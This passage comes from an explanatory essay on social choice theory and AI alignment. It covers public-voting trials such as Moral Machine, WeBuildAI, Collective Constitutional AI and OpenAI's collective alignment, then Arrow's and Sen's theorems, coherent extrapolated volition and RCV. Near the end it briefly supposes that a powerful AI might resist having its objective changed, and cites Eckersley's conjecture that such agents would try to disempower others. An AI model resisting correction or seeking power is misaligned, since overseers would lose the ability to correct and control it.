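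Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that raters might misreport their preferences to promote narratives they favor. Neither they nor Wojtowicz and colleagues document a case of raters strategically steering the training of a deployed model.

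## Trials in which people voted on how an AI should behave

In a few projects, researchers have used votes, or predicted votes, to set an AI system's rules. The early projects dealt with narrow decisions about car crashes and food deliveries. In later ones, Anthropic and OpenAI asked the public how chatbots should behave.

### Predicting how people would vote

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a system for deciding whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail and it can't avoid hurting someone. There is no time to hold a vote during a crash, so the system predicts how people would vote from choices they have already made.

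The choices came from Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors two possible outcomes of a crash and asks which the car should choose. About 1.3 million visitors made 18.3 million choices, about 14 each. The researchers described each outcome with 23 features, such as how many elderly people, doctors or dogs it involves and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. They estimated how much weight each visitor gave to each feature, then averaged the weights across visitors. In an emergency, the system picks the outcome that scores highest on the average weights.

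The researchers didn't need to choose between the usual voting rules. They use the average weights to predict a set of ballots, on which each option's position depends on its score plus random noise. They prove that on such ballots, the highest-scoring option wins or ties for first under any monotonic rule that treats all voters equally and all options equally, including plurality, Borda, Copeland and maximin. RCV isn't monotonic, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but it would elect the same option because the highest-scoring option is a Super Condorcet Winner.

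The rules give the same result because averaging has already removed the disagreements among voters that could make their results differ. Ballots that differ only by random noise around one set of scores can't produce a majority cycle or a center squeeze, so the averaging determines the outcome, whichever rule is applied afterward.

Noothigattu and colleagues compared the choices made using average weights with a Borda count based on each visitor's weights. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the two methods chose the same outcome 98.2 percent of the time with two options and 95.1 percent with ten. Averaging therefore approximates Borda well on these data, but this doesn't show that the individual weights are right. In a simulation with ten features, weights estimated from 30 choices per voter produced the correct group decision 84.3 percent of the time. Moral Machine visitors made about half as many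 choices, and the model had more than twice as many features. The weights that Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted to Moral Machine data also predicted people's choices poorly.

Averaging voters' weights also gives minorities less than their share. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) models two groups, each made up of people with the same preferences. Suppose a quarter of voters care only about one feature and the rest care only about another. If everyone is honest, the paper's formula implies that the minority gets its way in about 20 percent of disputed cases. If the groups' weights are more sharply opposed, at an angle of 150 degrees instead of 90, that falls to about 9 percent.

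The majority can take away the minority's remaining influence by lying. If its members claim to dislike the minority's feature by the right amount, the two groups' weights on that feature cancel out, and the majority wins every dispute. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority always wins when each group has settled on a fixed report that it has no reason to change, though sometimes no such pair of reports exists. Moral Machine visitors had little reason to lie because the site was set up to study moral judgment, but they would have a reason if their answers controlled real cars.

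The visitors also could not choose which features counted. The site's dilemmas varied people's gender and profession, and Noothigattu and colleagues themselves ask whether features like these should determine who lives.

### Ranking food deliveries by Borda count

*WeBuildAI*, a 2019 paper by Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, describes a similar system whose voters had a stake in the result. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh that sends surplus food to charities. The 23 voters were three staff members, eight representatives of charities, six volunteer drivers and six food donors. The people who eat the food had no vote, and the charities' staff spoke for them.

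The researchers selected eight factors that stakeholders had mentioned in earlier interviews, including travel time, local poverty and when a charity last received food. Each participant then chose between pairs of imaginary charities, and a computer estimated weights from those choices. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules. Ten of them decided that the estimated weights represented them better, and five preferred their own rules.

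When a donation arrives, the system uses each person's model to rank the eligible charities and combines the rankings with the Borda count. Participants proposed how to divide the votes among the groups, and the average of their proposals gave staff 46 percent, charities 24 percent, volunteers 19 percent and donors 11 percent. Each staff member's vote counts about eight times as much as each donor's. A human dispatcher sees the top twelve charities and makes the final choice.

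Lee and colleagues chose Borda partly because predicted rankings contain mistakes. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* proves that Borda's result on error-prone rankings is likely to match its result on people's true ones. It also proves that the same isn't true of any rule that always returns the majority's ranking when majority preferences are consistent. The second proof doesn't cover RCV, which can fail to elect a Condorcet winner, but RCV would still have worked badly with the database's 380 eligible charities. With 23 rankings, at least 357 charities would have had no first choices, so they would have started tied for last place.

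The participants mostly liked the Borda count, but they may not have known what the alternatives were. Three had trouble thinking of any. One donor compared the Borda count to the method that some California cities use to elect mayors, which is probably ranked-choice voting.

The researchers tested the system on 1,760 past donations. It spread them more evenly than the dispatchers had, with a Gini index of 42 instead of 68 (0 would mean that every charity received the same number). It also sent more food to poor areas and cut the median trip from 6.15 miles to 5.5. These are good results, but they come from a simulation. The researchers compared the system only with the dispatchers and with random choice, so we can't tell how much the voting contributed, or whether one staff member's weights, applied consistently, would have done as well.

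Lee and colleagues say it is "virtually impossible" for individuals to gain by misreporting their preferences, because each model affects many unpredictable decisions. They didn't test this claim, and it seems too strong. A charity that serves 500 people a month, when the average is 350, could improve its rank for most donations by claiming that size matters a great deal, without predicting any particular donation. One charity has only about 3 percent of the votes, but the eight together have 24 percent. They also didn't test whether a cluster of similar charities could change the ranking, as clones can under Borda.

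### Writing a constitution from public votes

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked the public for general principles instead. The team came from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization. They used Constitutional AI, a training method in which an AI model compares responses using written principles, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful".

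A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because such participants had produced poor data in a pilot. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add statements of their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person.

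Polis sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the share of the first group that agreed by the share of the second group that agreed. The cutoff turned out to be 0.723. These examples show how the score differs from a simple majority:

| Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | All participants | Score | Included? |
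|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 79% | 0.48 | No |
| 90% | 80% | 86% | 0.72 | No |
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this process a kind of majority rule. The principles do govern people who voted against them, but the test is much stricter than a majority vote, because a statement needs at least 72 percent support in both groups, however small either one is.

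Participants wrote most of the statements, but the organizers heavily influenced the final text. They supplied 21 statements to start, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. They later cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution couldn't fulfill, such as having the AI report illegal activity. They set the cutoff so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. Finally, they merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, which produced 75 clauses.

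### How duplicates or an organized group could have mattered

Near-duplicates matter less here than under Borda, because people vote on each statement separately. The researchers also counted ideas instead of statements when applying the cutoff, so ten versions of one idea couldn't displace nine others. They merged duplicates by hand so that training wouldn't give an idea extra weight just because many people had submitted it.

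Duplicates could still affect the result indirectly. Polis groups participants by their votes on all the statements, so many versions of one divisive statement would make the groups depend more on that issue. The change in groups could then change the scores of unrelated statements. Huang and colleagues suggest that future work check how much such choices change the result.

The scoring formula makes it fairly easy for an organized group to block a statement. Suppose 95 percent of the larger group and 90 percent of the smaller one agree with it, which gives a score of 0.86. If a quarter of the smaller group, about 9 percent of all participants, switches from "agree" to "disagree", the score drops to 0.62 and the statement fails. Polis might then group people differently, which could strengthen or weaken the effect. Getting an unpopular statement accepted is much harder, because it needs broad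 support in both groups.

Such a group would have had trouble organizing in this trial because the survey company chose the participants, and most of them voted on only a small part of the list. A vote open to anyone online would not have these protections. Huang and colleagues didn't test either kind of vote for manipulation by coalitions.

Ranked-choice voting would not have suited this task, because it elects one winner and the researchers wanted dozens of principles that could all apply together. People would also have had to rank 275 statements.

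### Did the public constitution change the model?

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one based on public input and the other written by Anthropic. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
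|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |

The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the reduction was comparatively large for disability. Its answers to political survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the whole political spectrum, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. When human raters judged how harmful the models were, the scores differed by 22 points, equivalent to the higher-scoring model winning about 53 percent of comparisons. The paper calls this measure "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better.

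These results show that a publicly sourced constitution can produce a usable model that behaves somewhat differently, but not that the model does what the voters wanted. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well either model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) also identifies this as an open question.

Participants also didn't vote on what to do when principles conflict. Most people might agree that an assistant should be helpful and avoid harm, but that doesn't settle whether it should comply with a borderline request, warn or refuse. The trial left such trade-offs to the model. It also gave every principle equal weight, though some probably mattered much more to people than others.

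### OpenAI's rankings of specific responses

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a trial in which people judged particular responses instead of principles. It had about 1,000 participants, as did earlier pilot studies that OpenAI had mentioned in February 2025. The participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States, and all could read English. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about what an AI should do, ranked four responses to each prompt, and explained their choices.

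The company had an AI model rank the same responses according to its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. People's rankings agreed with the model's about 80 percent of the time on average. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure is not a reliable measure of support for the Spec, because the model had been trained on data about human preferences and its rankings might have matched people's fairly often whatever the Spec said.

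Participants filled in ranked ballots, but OpenAI looked for patterns of disagreement and turned them into proposed changes instead of picking winners by RCV or any other voting rule. In one version, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. In another, an AI model wrote proposals and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. If closeness means the number of pairs ordered the same way, the second version resembles the Kemeny rule, except that it can choose only among rankings that some wording of the Spec would produce.

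OpenAI's reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. They considered safety policy and practical limits as well as public preferences, and were less likely to adopt changes to the Spec's highest-level rules. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

OpenAI also chose the prompts and generated the responses. It designed three of the four responses to represent different opinions, which makes near-duplicates unlikely but leaves out any opinion that its staff didn't think of and its models didn't produce. An organized group among the participants could have influenced which proposals reached the reviewers, but it couldn't have forced a change. OpenAI doesn't report testing for such influence.

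### Whether public votes bind any company

Of these trials, Collective Constitutional AI came closest to a binding vote, because a formula fixed in advance turned votes into training principles. But those principles governed a research model, and staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI have kept a central role in writing the rules for their main products. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026) describes helping to write Claude's constitution as an Anthropic employee. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls collective alignment a public feedback mechanism, which is a weaker role than deciding the rules. *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026) notes that OpenAI has nonetheless called for democratic processes to make key decisions about AI.

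*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) builds on the earlier trials. It uses the idea of sortition, or choosing a representative panel by lot, to try to make the raters behind RLHF resemble the American adult population. It then uses the 75-clause public constitution to judge the resulting models.

*Living constitutions* (November 2026) proposes that citizens keep drafting, testing and revising a constitution that marks which of its provisions remain contested. Unlike the earlier trials, it tests the process against bad actors, though the citizens are simulated. The process holds up even when half the citizens act in bad faith, provided that three-quarters of the smaller body that deliberates on changes act in good faith. An organized group would therefore gain more by seeking seats in that body than by recruiting more voters.

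## The argument over what the theorems imply for AI objectives

In each of these trials, somebody had to decide how to combine people's judgments. Some researchers argue that Arrow's theorem leaves no acceptable way to do so. They object to the common view, stated as a thesis in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), that an AI system serving many people should maximize the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences. If preferences can't be aggregated, the system has nothing to maximize. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) takes Arrow's theorem to mean that humanity has no single coherent objective, but accepts that human welfare can rise without one.

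### Mishra's case against universal alignment

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies the theorem directly to RLHF:

1. RLHF combines different raters' rankings of an AI system's outputs.
2. A democratic way of combining them should treat raters equally and meet Arrow's conditions.
3. No rule meets all of those conditions.
4. So no voting rule can align an AI system with everyone by democratic means.

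Mishra recommends that developers publish the voting rule they use, and that they build systems for particular groups instead of one system for everybody.

The conclusion is too strong. Under Arrow's theorem, a rule can still treat raters equally, as the Borda count does, but it has to give up another condition. The easiest one to give up is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

Mishra's example supports a weaker claim. Thirty percent of raters rank three outputs 1, 2, 3; 45 percent rank them 2, 3, 1; and 25 percent rank them 3, 1, 2. Plurality elects output 2, while RCV eliminates output 3 and elects output 1 by 55 to 45. (The paper attributes these results to the wrong rules.) Two developers whose raters hold identical views could therefore train different systems by using different voting rules, which is a good reason to publish the rule.

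The theorem gives less support to building narrower systems. It applies to any group of two or more people choosing among three or more options, so a smaller group helps only if its members' preferences are more alike.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Mishra also relies on a theorem about individual rights. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) proved that no rule that accepts every profile can satisfy both the Pareto condition and a very weak requirement called minimal liberalism. Minimal liberalism requires that at least two people each have the final say over one pair of options that differ only in some private matter.

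Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude disapproves of the book but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it but would be even happier if Prude had to.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

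Prude has the final say between reading the book and nobody reading it, which rules out "Prude reads it". Lewd likewise has the final say between reading it and nobody reading it, which rules out "nobody reads it". That leaves "Lewd reads it", but both people prefer "Prude reads it", so the Pareto condition rules that out too.

In Mishra's version, two raters rank three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it isn't, and that its agenda is complicated. Rater A ranks them complicated, fascist, not fascist. Rater B ranks them not fascist, complicated, fascist. These rankings don't produce the contradiction Mishra finds, because choosing "not fascist" violates neither the raters' rights nor the Pareto condition. The paradox would appear if B instead ranked them fascist, not fascist, complicated, since both raters would then prefer "fascist" to "not fascist".

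Even a corrected example would fit RLHF poorly, because a statement that every user sees isn't any one person's private matter. Sen's theorem is more relevant if users choose settings for their own assistants. Julian Blau proved in 1975 that the paradox arises only when people have preferences about one another's private choices, as Prude and Lewd do. A developer can let users control their own settings and ignore what they want for other people, but this sometimes violates the Pareto condition. The theorem implies only that conflicts arise in some preference profiles, which is weaker than Mishra's conclusion that RLHF can't respect the private values of more than one rater.

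### Choosing a rule anyway

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) draws the opposite lesson from Arrow's theorem, that a group should weaken IIA and then compare the many rules that become possible. RLHF already contains a voting rule, so if the group doesn't choose one, the training formula determines which rule is used. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that if the raters are unrepresentative contractors, the result doesn't reflect society's preferences.

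Conitzer and colleagues suggest several ways to make the choice explicit. A developer could have a jury rank the same responses, then combine the rankings with a stated voting rule before fitting a reward model. The developer could also predict how a representative population would vote on each response. On a controversial question, the system could pick several winners and present them as a list of typical answers.

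This is a convincing reply to Mishra's argument from Arrow, but social choice theory may not identify the best rule. The paper's own example has 23 voters:

- four rank A, B, C and four rank A, C, B;
- nine rank B, C, A;
- four rank C, A, B and two rank C, B, A.

RCV eliminates C and elects A by 12 to 11. The Borda count gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20, the reverse of RCV's ranking. Ranked pairs elects B, because it resolves the majority cycle here by ignoring the narrowest win. A developer can use theory to learn which properties each rule has, but somebody still has to decide which properties matter for an AI system. Conitzer and colleagues do not settle even whether every rater's vote should count equally.

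### Acting only where people agree

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, accept that Arrow's theorem rules out a complete and rational social ranking. They distinguish direct alignment, in which a system serves its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it also takes account of everyone else it affects. They argue that social alignment is still possible in a partial form, in which the system never contradicts the rankings on which society generally agrees. For example, people may all prefer A to B and A to C while disagreeing about B and C. Rights, laws and political institutions then have to deal with the remaining disagreements.

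Unanimous preferences never form a cycle, but Korinek and Balwit also want to include near-universal agreement, such as the view that saving lives is good. Near-universal preferences can cycle. Suppose ten people rank ten options in the same circular order, but each person starts one place after the previous person. Nine of the ten then prefer each option to the next, and nine prefer the last to the first. With enough options, a cycle can occur at any level of agreement short of unanimity. Real opinions are unlikely to be so neatly arranged, so this is mainly a gap in the theory.

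A bigger practical problem is that people disagree most about the cases where a developer most needs guidance. In the example of nine ballots about a borderline request, no more than six of the nine voters agree on how to rank any two options, but the system still has to comply, warn or refuse.

*Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, a student essay, objects that Sen's theorem also threatens Korinek and Balwit's appeal to rights. The theorem shows that rights can conflict with unanimous preferences, but a society can give rights priority in those cases, as long as the rights don't conflict with one another.

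### Coherent extrapolated volition

An older proposal also relies on agreement, but among people's improved wishes rather than their actual ones. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, suggested that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had matured further together. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's sense, Fred wants box B. The AI would predict these corrected wishes for everyone and act where they cohere.

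Yudkowsky's proposal differed from a majority vote because a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of people might cancel out a weak, confused one held by 60 percent. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI would ask its programmers or shut down instead of guessing. The procedure was a starting point that humanity's informed wishes could replace.

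lukeprog (2011), in *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that people's values might still differ once they knew all the facts. If the AI needs a single utility function, it must then combine conflicting preferences, and Arrow's theorem applies if those preferences are only rankings. The post argued that they are more than rankings, because the brain records how strong a preference is in a natural unit, the rate at which neurons fire.

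Commenters raised several objections. Kaj Sotala suspected that the neuroscience was oversimplified. Wei Dai argued that even if each brain uses a particular scale, adding up people's preferences on that basis would be morally indefensible. Another commenter, roystgnr, imagined someone who could modify their own mind and multiply all their utilities by 100. None of that person's own decisions would change, but they would have a hundred times as much influence on the group's decisions.

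*A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), another LessWrong post, cited a 1977 theorem by Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler that extends Arrow's result to strengths of preference. The commenter Qiaochu Yuan explained that the theorem assumes utilities have no fixed scale, so a rule has to rescale them before adding them up. Suppose we set everyone's favorite option to 1 and their least favorite to 0. One person values comply, warn and refuse at 1, 0.6 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Warn wins with a total of 1.1, against 1 for each of the others. Removing refuse changes the result even though it wasn't winning, because comply and warn tie at 1 each after rescaling.

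Fixing everyone's scale in advance avoids this, but then somebody has to choose the scales, as with the weights in Harsanyi's theorem. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that independence from other options isn't always morally appealing. If everyone has the same budget to spend on bringing options about or preventing them, and an option disappears, the people who were paying to prevent it can spend that money elsewhere. It then seems fair for the result to change.

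Yudkowsky's original proposal never required a complete ranking, so Arrow's theorem doesn't block it. The harder problems are comparing the strength of different people's wishes and choosing the initial procedure. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the programmers would have to choose that procedure and that different starting points might lead to different results.

### When the principles themselves conflict

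In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley raises a problem that better information about voters would not solve. Eckersley thinks Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems, and relies instead on population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. A system that allocates medical care, for instance, may affect how many people live as well as how well they live.

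The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that several plausible principles in this field conflict. The simplest case in Eckersley's paper has four principles. In this illustration of it, three of them each make a population at least as good as the one before:

| Population | Compared with the one above | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people with a welfare of 100 | – | – |
| 1,000 people at 101 and a million at 1 | Not worse | Making people better off and adding lives worth living is never bad |
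| 1,001,000 people at 2 | At least as good | Equality can make up for a loss to a small, fortunate group |
| 1,001,000 people at 3 | Better | Everyone is better off |

The last population must therefore be better than the first. But the fourth principle is that some population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living. If the first population is such a high-welfare population, the principles contradict one another. A unanimous vote wouldn't resolve the contradiction, because every voter might hold all four principles.

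Eckersley argues that people are too uncertain and divided for a developer to reject one of the principles, so an AI system that makes high-stakes decisions should have an uncertain objective. The system could leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, but at least two of the four comparisons would have to stay open, because three settled comparisons would determine the fourth. It could instead assign probabilities to different rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the principles' probabilities of being violated add up to at least 100 percent, and at least one principle has a 25 percent or greater chance of being violated.

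An uncertain system still has to act. If it maximizes the average of several possible utility functions, weighted by their probabilities, that average is a single objective and the impossibility result applies again. Uncertainty helps only if the system behaves differently in unclear cases. For example, Eckersley suggests that it ask for supervision unless one action is clearly more likely to be best.

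Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will nearly always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives will try to disempower only people or systems that threaten a wide range of objectives. Neither conjecture has a proof, and the second is doubtful because resources and control are useful for almost any objective.

### Checking the theorems' premises

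Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem make assumptions that a developer can sometimes avoid, but every way of avoiding them has a cost.

| Change | Theorem it escapes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one policy instead of a ranking | Arrow's, as originally stated | No agreed second choice if the policy proves unworkable |
| Vote between only two options | Both | Whoever picks the two can decide the result |
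| Randomize | Both, in that no fixed person dictates | A good compromise can lose |
| Let users choose for themselves | Both, on private matters | Users' choices can harm other people |
| Revise the decision later | Neither | The policy may keep changing |
| Measure strength of preference | Arrow's, if people's scales are comparable | People have a reason to exaggerate |

Choosing a single policy instead of a full ranking avoids Arrow's theorem itself, but Gibbard–Satterthwaite still applies, and Conitzer and colleagues note that a theorem similar to Arrow's covers rules that return only a winner. A reward model does need a full ranking, but Halpern and colleagues point out that the ranking matters only for how it affects the system's behavior. Ranking two terrible responses in the wrong order may do no harm if the system never gives either.

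Arrow's theorem needs only three options, so it still applies to a language model, which has unlimited options. But having so many options makes IIA less attractive, because a reward model that could rank two responses only from direct comparisons between them would be useless for most responses. According to *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026), Qiu proved Arrow-style impossibility results in 2025 for rules that must generalize from a limited sample of preferences.

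Randomizing makes more sense for individual responses than for an objective that developers set once. A chatbot that answers a disputed question many times can give each side a share of the answers, but a single draw that sets the objective for everyone gives the losing side no later chance. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that always giving the same answer might be unfair. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) finds that standard RLHF can fail to select a Condorcet winner, a failure that a maximal lottery avoids.

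Separate settings work well for tone or style, where one user's choice barely affects anyone else, but they don't work for requests that could hurt other people, including many that a system might refuse. Korinek and Balwit give the example of a recommendation system that keeps users engaged but increases political polarization. Conitzer and colleagues warn that building separate systems for different groups could also divide people unnecessarily, and that the systems might come into conflict. A national government may need a single system for all its citizens.

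Being able to revise a decision makes mistakes less harmful, but the same theorems apply to each new vote. In the three-voter cycle, refuse can replace comply, warn can replace refuse, and comply can then replace warn, each time by two votes to one. Requiring more than two-thirds of the votes for a change would stop this, but it would also make a bad first choice harder to replace. Yudkowsky worried about this kind of inertia and argued that an AI's starting rules shouldn't include steps that are hard to undo.

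Strength of preference is hard to compare between people, and getting people to report it honestly is even harder. Gibbard's theorem applies to scores too, and with many raters a strategyproof training method can lose nearly all of the possible value. Reading preferences directly from people's brains would prevent them from lying, but they would still have the incentive to change themselves that roystgnr described.

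No voting rule determines who has the power to set the options. Opening nominations to everyone spreads that power, but it also makes it easier to add near-copies and decoys, so the rule then needs to be independent of clones.

### What RCV would do with an AI objective

When a group uses RCV to choose one of several draft policies for an AI system, near-copies of a draft can't split its vote. Coalitions have little chance of changing the result if there is a clear favorite, but manipulation is much easier if there isn't.

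The greater danger is a center squeeze like the one in the nine-ballot example, where RCV eliminates warn. Suppose everyone values their first choice at 1, their last at 0 and their second at some number *v* in between. Comply is worth 4 in total, refuse 3 + 2*v* and warn 2 + 7*v*. Warn is the best option if *v* is more than 2/7 (about 0.29), but RCV elects refuse whatever *v* is.

Center squeezes are rare in American elections, but most of those elections have only two strong candidates. A vote on several drafts of an AI's objective, ranging from permissive to cautious and each with committed supporters, could be more like Alaska's special election in August 2022, which had a center squeeze. Alaskans could vote on the same candidates again less than three months later. A developer can also retrain a chatbot, but only after people have acted on its answers, and a much more powerful system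 might resist having its objective changed.

When a mistake is hard to reverse, RCV's tendency to eliminate compromises therefore seems to outweigh its resistance to manipulation. That resistance protects the result that honest votes would produce, which is worth little if most voters would prefer a different option.

A group can combine the two by electing the Condorcet winner if there is one and using RCV otherwise. In Durand's model, this variant resists coalitions as well as RCV does, and it elects "warn" on the nine ballots. However, it gives up later-no-harm, and voters can sometimes get a result they prefer by not voting.

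This rule is also more vulnerable to clones than RCV. Suppose the group replaces warn with three wordings of the same policy, and the nine voters' preferences among the wordings form a majority cycle. Each wording loses to another, so there is no Condorcet winner, and the group falls back on RCV. Only two voters rank any of the three wordings first, so RCV eliminates them all and elects refuse. The group can prevent this by merging near-identical drafts before the vote, but somebody then has to decide which differences matter.
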